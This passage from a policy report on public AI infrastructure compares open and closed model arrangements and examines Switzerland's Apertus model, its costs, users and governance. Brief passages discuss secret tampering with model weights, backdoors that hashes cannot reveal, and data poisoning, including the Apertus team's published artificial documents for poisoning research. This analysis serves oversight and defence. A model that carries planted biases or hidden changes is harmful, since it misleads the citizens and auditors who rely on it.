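| Several suppliers | 2: fails if one government can stop them all | 2: another model may accept the work | 1: comparing outputs reveals some changes | 2: a second model is ready, but the platform may not be |
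| Weights shared among allies | 2: the copy stays, but updates can stop | 1: partners may set conditions | 2: each partner can check its own copy | 2: another approved host can run it |
| Private state model | 3: no foreign supplier can stop it | 3: the state sets the terms | 1: insiders can alter it in secret | 2: the state owns it, but few people know it |
| Open weights, self-hosted | 3: the copy keeps running | 2: some licences forbid uses | 2: a hash shows changes, but not backdoors | 2: any host can run it, but a new model needs new tests |
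| Fully open model, self-hosted | 3: the copy keeps running | 3: an open source licence allows any use | 2: the data helps auditors, but insiders can still retrain it | 2: the same as for open weights |

The second table covers the other three considerations. A high score for misuse or cost means that the risk or the cost is low.

| Arrangement | Outside scrutiny | Misuse risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
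| Closed weights on own machines | 1: auditors can question the model but not open it | 3: the weights stay sealed | 1: the office pays for a server and a licence |
| Escrow | 0: the agent keeps the weights secret | 2: thieves have another copy to target | 2: deposit fees, plus a server in reserve |
| Continuity, notice and fixed versions | 1: the contract can include an audit | 3: the supplier keeps its safeguards | 3: mostly lawyers' and testers' time |
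| Several suppliers | 1: outsiders can at most compare outputs | 3: each supplier keeps its safeguards | 2: every model needs its own tests |
| Weights shared among allies | 1: only approved auditors get in | 2: there are more copies to steal | 1: each country needs a secure site |
| Private state model | 0: the government decides who may look | 2: the state has to guard the weights | 1: affordable only on an open base |
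| Open weights, self-hosted | 2: anyone can test the original weights | 3 for a model already public, 0 for a new one far ahead in hacking or biology | 1: servers and staff, often idle |
| Fully open model, self-hosted | 3: anyone can also study the training data | The same as for open weights | 1: the same, and the model is usually weaker |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a court that expects sanctions cares far more about withdrawal than a parks department does. For most offices, a closed model with a fixed-version clause and an open model in reserve would provide good protection at a modest price.

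### What openness still adds

Most of these arrangements protect an institution from its supplier much more than they protect citizens from the institution. Published weights have an advantage in protecting citizens.

Suppose a claimant loses a disability payment and their lawyer suspects that the summary left out a medical letter. If the office uses a model with sealed weights, an expert needs the developer's consent to examine it, or a court order that a foreign developer might resist. If the weights are open, the expert can download the original model the same day. An opposition party or a journalist can do the same before an election, without telling the government what they are looking for.

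Open weights also remain available. If the case reaches an appeal court four years later, the court's expert can run the same model on the same file. With a closed model, the developer may have retired that version by then, and the court would have to judge a summary that nobody could reproduce.

None of this works fully unless the office discloses what it runs. The expert needs the fine-tuned version and the standing instructions as well as the original weights, and only a law or a court can make an unwilling office hand them over.

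A court that has to order disclosure anyway can also order confidential disclosure of a closed model. In a case the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 2008, experts examined a breathalyser's secret source code and found an error that could affect some results. The court required a correction, and the code did not have to be made public. Embedded assessors already examine closed models on similar terms.

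*Beyond the Binary* suggests letting only vetted researchers download risky models, as the UK Biobank does with health data, or having them work in a sandbox that never exposes the raw weights. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a newer cryptographic test, run on a small Gemini model, that was designed to keep both the questions and the weights confidential. An auditor could use a similar method to test a supplier's model on real case files without showing the supplier the files, though the auditor would learn only how the model answers.

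Confidential access doesn't reduce misuse if the model's weights are already public, but it is clearly safer than publishing the weights of a model that is much better at hacking than any open model.

Confidential access also depends on who grants it, because a government or developer that chooses the auditors can exclude its critics. An independent court solves most of this problem if it can appoint an expert and compel both the government and the developer to cooperate. Where the courts are weak, an opposition party can at least test a model with published weights, although it may never find out whether the ministry is running the same one.

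## Proposals for public AI infrastructure

A developer can publish a model's weights at almost no cost, but a benefits office that uses them has to pay for servers, staff and testing. After a year or two it will also want a better model, which it can't build itself. Advocates of public AI want governments to pay for these things together. They define public AI as AI computing, data and models that are publicly funded, accountable to the public and available for anyone to use.

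### Why weights alone are not enough

*If open source is to win, it must go public* calls weights "inert" on their own. Most open source software runs on an ordinary laptop, but a large model needs expensive chips to answer each question. Companies also tend to keep secret the later training and surrounding software that make a model useful. The developer of a closed service can collect users' corrections and use them to train the next version, but if a thousand offices run their own copies of an open model, the corrections stay scattered across those offices.

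The point about chips is weaker than it was in 2025, because commercial hosts now rent out leading open models cheaply. *If open source is to win, it must go public* replies that hosts can change their terms or disappear, but an office can then take the same weights to another host. The supply of future models is a more serious problem. In May 2025, people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about 6 million times a month and the fully open OLMo 2 7B only 29,000 times. Most of these people therefore relied on Meta to keep releasing models.

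### What the advocates propose

The Public AI Network (2024) made an early statement of the idea. It credits the phrase "public AI" to a 2023 article by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. The group wants access to be free or at cost, the public to have ultimate control over development, and funding to last, so that no company can later restrict access to the results. It compares public AI to libraries, highways and the BBC, and argues that regulation lets a society slow AI development but not direct it.

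*If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that governments should pay for running models and training them further, as well as for the first training run, and that companies should make commitments on openness and safety. Its first author, Joshua Tan, also leads a service that runs public models and would benefit from such funding.

The most detailed plan comes from two European organisations, the Bertelsmann Stiftung and Open Future. Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public AI*, set out three pathways:

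- **Computing:** Governments guarantee time on public supercomputers to fully open projects and coordinate the machines they already have.
- **Data:** Public bodies create high-quality datasets that anyone can use, with rules to stop companies from simply extracting the value.
- **Models:** Governments make sure that there is always at least one fully open model close to the best closed ones, which the plan calls a capstone model, along with smaller specialised models.

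A new public institution would coordinate all this. Sieker and colleagues also rate projects on a "gradient of publicness", which has six levels.

| Level | What the public gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components that a company shares | PyTorch, Meta's AI programming tools |
| 2 | A company's platform that also serves public goals | Hugging Face |
| 3 | Publicly funded computing | The EU's AI Factories |
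| 4 | Publicly funded data, tests and tools | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech |
| 5 | A fully open model trained on commercial computers | OLMo |
| 6 | Public data, model and computers | Spain's ALIA |

The gradient is useful for finding where a project still depends on a company, but less useful for judging the danger from the project's owner. Sieker and colleagues count democratic control as part of publicness, but a government that owns the data, the model and the computers is also in the best position to misuse them.

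In *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) studied what nine governments were doing and found four approaches. They define public AI as any government effort to develop AI, from chips to finished applications, even if companies do all the work. This definition excludes open source projects without government backing. The last column of the table applies their findings to capture.

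| Approach | What the government does | Example | Danger of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Buys AI from companies or accepts it as a gift | IndiaAI | Companies gain power, and officials learn little about the technology |
| Networked collaboration | Funds universities and non-profits | New York's Empire AI | A government can cut the funding |
| State-corporate fusion | Owns or steers companies | China | Leaders can direct AI developers themselves |
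| Public option | Builds and runs its own service | Japan's ABCI computer | Whoever runs the government may control the service |

Under this broad definition, a government could have a large public AI programme and still depend completely on Amazon and OpenAI. Outsourcing is popular because it is quick, whereas a university network needs years of steady funding before it can compete with companies for staff.

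### Apertus, the Swiss model

Switzerland has gone further than most countries with the university approach. Its two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the fully open model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia chips. Training the larger model used up to 4,096 of them. The training text contained 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English.

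The team followed unusually strict data rules and used only openly available text. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists what automated programs should not copy. The team applied the January 2025 versions of these files, even to copies of the web that others had made years earlier. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text. During training, it left some words out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, which makes it harder for a model to memorize a document. In tests, the model could not reproduce passages even when they had appeared 128 times in its training data.

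These rules lower a public body's legal risk but exclude text that competitors use. The model scored lower than two open-weight models of similar size from 2024.

| Test (scores in %) | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Coding and mathematics, average | 54.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 |
| Cultural knowledge, average | 61.5 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
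| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

Apertus scored highest among the fully open models on cultural knowledge, but it scored lower than Meta's model on knowledge of Switzerland. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute its weak coding and mathematics scores partly to the lack of a later training stage that most rival models had gone through.

Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. It handles images and audio, reasons better and reads up to 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. The benefits office can now give it a hundred-page file of about 70,000 tokens, which was slightly too long for the first version. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that version 2.0 is due in 2027.

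### What it cost and who runs it

EPFL's *Apertus* reports that Apertus and related specialist models received more than 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip working for an hour), plus money from the universities' supervisory board and from Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company. The main training run took about 6 million of those hours. Assuming that a chip like those in the Alps supercomputer rents for $2.50 an hour, that run was worth about $15 million.

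Other research projects also use the computing. Petersen reports in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* that the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, gave out 8.5 million GPU hours in its third call for large research projects. Repeating Apertus's main training run would take about 70% of that amount. The project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about how to share the machine.

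Swisscom offers Apertus to Swiss businesses, and CSCS runs it for Swiss academics. Abroad, the main host is the Public AI Inference Utility, the service that Tan leads. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced that the service had set aside over 115,000 GPU hours for Apertus, equivalent to about 13 chips running for a year. That is enough for three copies of the larger model if each needs four chips. Metagov, the non-profit behind the service, has paid for the team with grants from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and others. So the Swiss public paid for the training, but foreign users depend partly on charity to run the model. This supports Tan's argument that governments should budget for running models as well as training them.

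The project has also begun to recover some of the scattered feedback. Proton, the Swiss company whose email service the International Criminal Court's prosecutor turned to, has an AI assistant called Lumo. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton will give the Apertus researchers the feedback that users volunteer.

Apertus is under the Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone downloading version 1.5 must also accept a separate use policy. The Swiss AI Initiative's download page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, strongly advises users to install new weights every six months. The team handles requests to delete personal data by changing its filters and releasing updated weights. An office that kept the same weights so that its summaries stayed consistent might therefore still be using a model trained on data that someone had asked the team to remove.

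### Who uses Apertus

The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how a local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model and installed it in the canton's own data centre. Previously, staff could use online translators such as DeepL but had to remove any confidential details by hand. The canton planned to start with about 100 employees who translate every day. The migration office, which handles personal documents in many languages, benefits most.

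Ticino had previously used Mistral's open-weight Mixtral in the same translation software. It switched to Apertus partly because Apertus's training data is published as well as its weights. Ticino kept the software when it changed models, which is slight evidence that open weights make switching easier.

AI Singapore based one version of SEA-LION on Apertus because it wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. People have downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times, though many downloads probably never led to regular use.

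The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 followed instructions better and more readily indicated when it lacked information. But it still trailed commercial models on the criterion Liip considers most important, which is whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip had not used it for any client by September 2026. The benefits office would have the same concern, since a fluent summary that adds a detail missing from the file could cost a claimant money.

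### Smaller and looser programmes

The Dutch government has taken a similar but less ambitious approach. In 2023 it gave €13.5 million to the research organisation TNO, the academic computing cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute to build a language model called GPT-NL from scratch. They began training it in 2025, partly on archives that Dutch news publishers had agreed to supply. Relying on publishers' consent avoids copyright disputes but leaves the developers with much less text than a company that copies the open web has.

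The American National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing, data and software, but doesn't build a model. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. In May 2025 it was still a pilot, and Sitaraman and Parek found that most of its resources were donations from companies. Amazon's cloud business provided computing, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to their models. A researcher who used donated access to look for bias in Claude would depend on Anthropic, which could stop donating.

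### Can public budgets keep up?

The public model projects are much smaller than those of the leading developers. If a leading system costs $500 million, which is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' estimate, it costs more than 30 times the assumed value of Apertus's main training run. That value excludes staff and failed experiments. Training Apertus 70B took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than five times as many, for the largest Llama 3.1 model back in 2024.

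An engineer at Artificialy, speaking to Swissinfo, estimated that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. A capstone model close to the best closed models would therefore need a much larger budget. Ten governments could raise $500 million by paying $50 million each, which most rich countries can afford. But they would have to pay again every year or so to keep up with the closed models, and agree each time on who trains the model and which languages it should be strongest in.

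Imanol Schlag, co-leader of Apertus, says that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). That seems reasonable for much public work. In Artificialy's own translation tests, the small Apertus scored 90% before fine-tuning and 94% after. The larger Apertus scored 92% and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 91.4%, both apparently without such fine-tuning. Artificialy sells the tool, so its scores need an independent check, but they are consistent with the German MÖVE benchmark, where Apertus came close to the best models on summaries.

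A public model with the abilities of Apertus wouldn't be enough for cyber defence, or for a court case with a million tokens of evidence. Artificialy also finds it weaker than other open models at tasks that require the AI to complete several steps by itself. Governments with limited money would probably get more from shared servers, test files and fine-tuned models for ordinary office work than from a capstone model, and they could use most of these with any open model. The case for a capstone model would become much stronger if companies stopped publishing weights.

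### Chips and other foreign parts

Apertus belongs at the highest level of the Bertelsmann standard because its data, model and computer are all public. But the American company HPE built the computer, Alps, with Nvidia chips, and the team adapted Nvidia's software for the training and needed help from its suppliers. A fault in Nvidia's driver, the program that lets the computer use the chips, caused unpredictable slowdowns until the engineers turned off the feature responsible. They had to work around a separate memory problem while they waited for a driver update.

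A computer already running in Lugano can keep running without the American government's permission, so Switzerland's dependence on American chips mostly affects repairs and the next computer. In January 2025 the government published a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Switzerland, but it dropped the rule that May, before the limits took effect. If a similar rule were introduced, Switzerland could still run Apertus but might struggle to train a successor.

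Ticino's servers pose the same problem on a much smaller scale, and the canton could keep a few spare chips in storage. Sieker and colleagues accept that a government can't own everything and recommend coordinating public and private resources. That makes sense as long as governments are honest about what they still import, because a ministry that believes its system is fully sovereign has less reason to buy spare chips.

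### Who protects a public model from its government?

Supporters of public AI mostly worry about companies, but a minister could also use a publicly owned model as a partisan chatbot. *If open source is to win, it must go public* acknowledges that public AI could be captured but argues that concentrated private power is a greater risk. It cites CERN, the European Research Council and W3C, the web's standards body, as institutions built to resist capture.

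These examples are encouraging, but public broadcasters are a better comparison because ministers are more likely to care how a chatbot explains a benefit cut than what CERN finds out about particles. Broadcasters' record of political independence is mixed. In January 2016, a Polish law let the treasury minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television and radio, whom a separate broadcasting council had previously appointed.

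Poland's experience shows the limits of an independent board. The board can refuse a minister's request, but a parliamentary majority may be able to replace it or cut its budget. A board is harder to capture if its members' terms end in different years, if parliament, courts and universities each choose some of them, and if its funding is fixed for several years. University researchers develop Apertus, which gives it some distance from politicians. But the board that supervises the universities helps fund the project, and the Swiss government appoints most of that board's members.

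An international developer would be harder still for one government to control. Tan and colleagues cite a proposal for an "Airbus for AI", in which several countries' public utilities would build models together. A Dutch minister who wanted to change how the model described Dutch politics would have to persuade the other partners, but could fine-tune the ministry's own copy without asking them.

Published training records make interference in the original model easier to detect. The Apertus team releases its data, code and intermediate versions of the weights, along with a charter of principles for the model's answers. If a government ordered the team to train the next version on thousands of flattering articles about the prime minister, a journalist could find them in the data. If the government also ordered the team to omit those articles from the published data, someone who repeated part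 of the training might notice different results.

But this works only if outsiders read the records. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment of the public summary of the training data, gave the general information section full marks for consistency but under 48 out of 100 for clarity. A few hundred harmful documents would also be hard to spot among trillions of tokens. The Apertus team has at least made that problem easier to study by adding artificial documents to the training text for research on data poisoning and publishing them.

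Openness also does not remove unintended faults. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reports that Apertus reproduces biases found in the large commercial models. The published data can help researchers trace those biases, but the developers still have to fix them.

Having several public providers would also make it easier to detect changes to a model. If a ministry, a university and a foreign non-profit all run the same version of Apertus, a citizen can put the same question to each and compare the answers. A striking difference would suggest that the ministry had changed its copy or its standing instructions. A fault in the original weights would affect all three, so governments also need models from more than one public developer for comparison.

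The hosting agency may be the best place to put a check on ministers. Suppose the benefits office has to use a model run by a separate public agency, and the law requires that agency to publish every change to the weights and standing instructions. A minister who wants a partisan chatbot then has to ask the agency, which can refuse, as a closed supplier could, but has duties under public law. If the agency agrees, it has to publish the change. If it makes the change secretly, an official there has broken the law and may have colleagues willing to report it. The same minister should therefore not be able to dismiss the agency's head.
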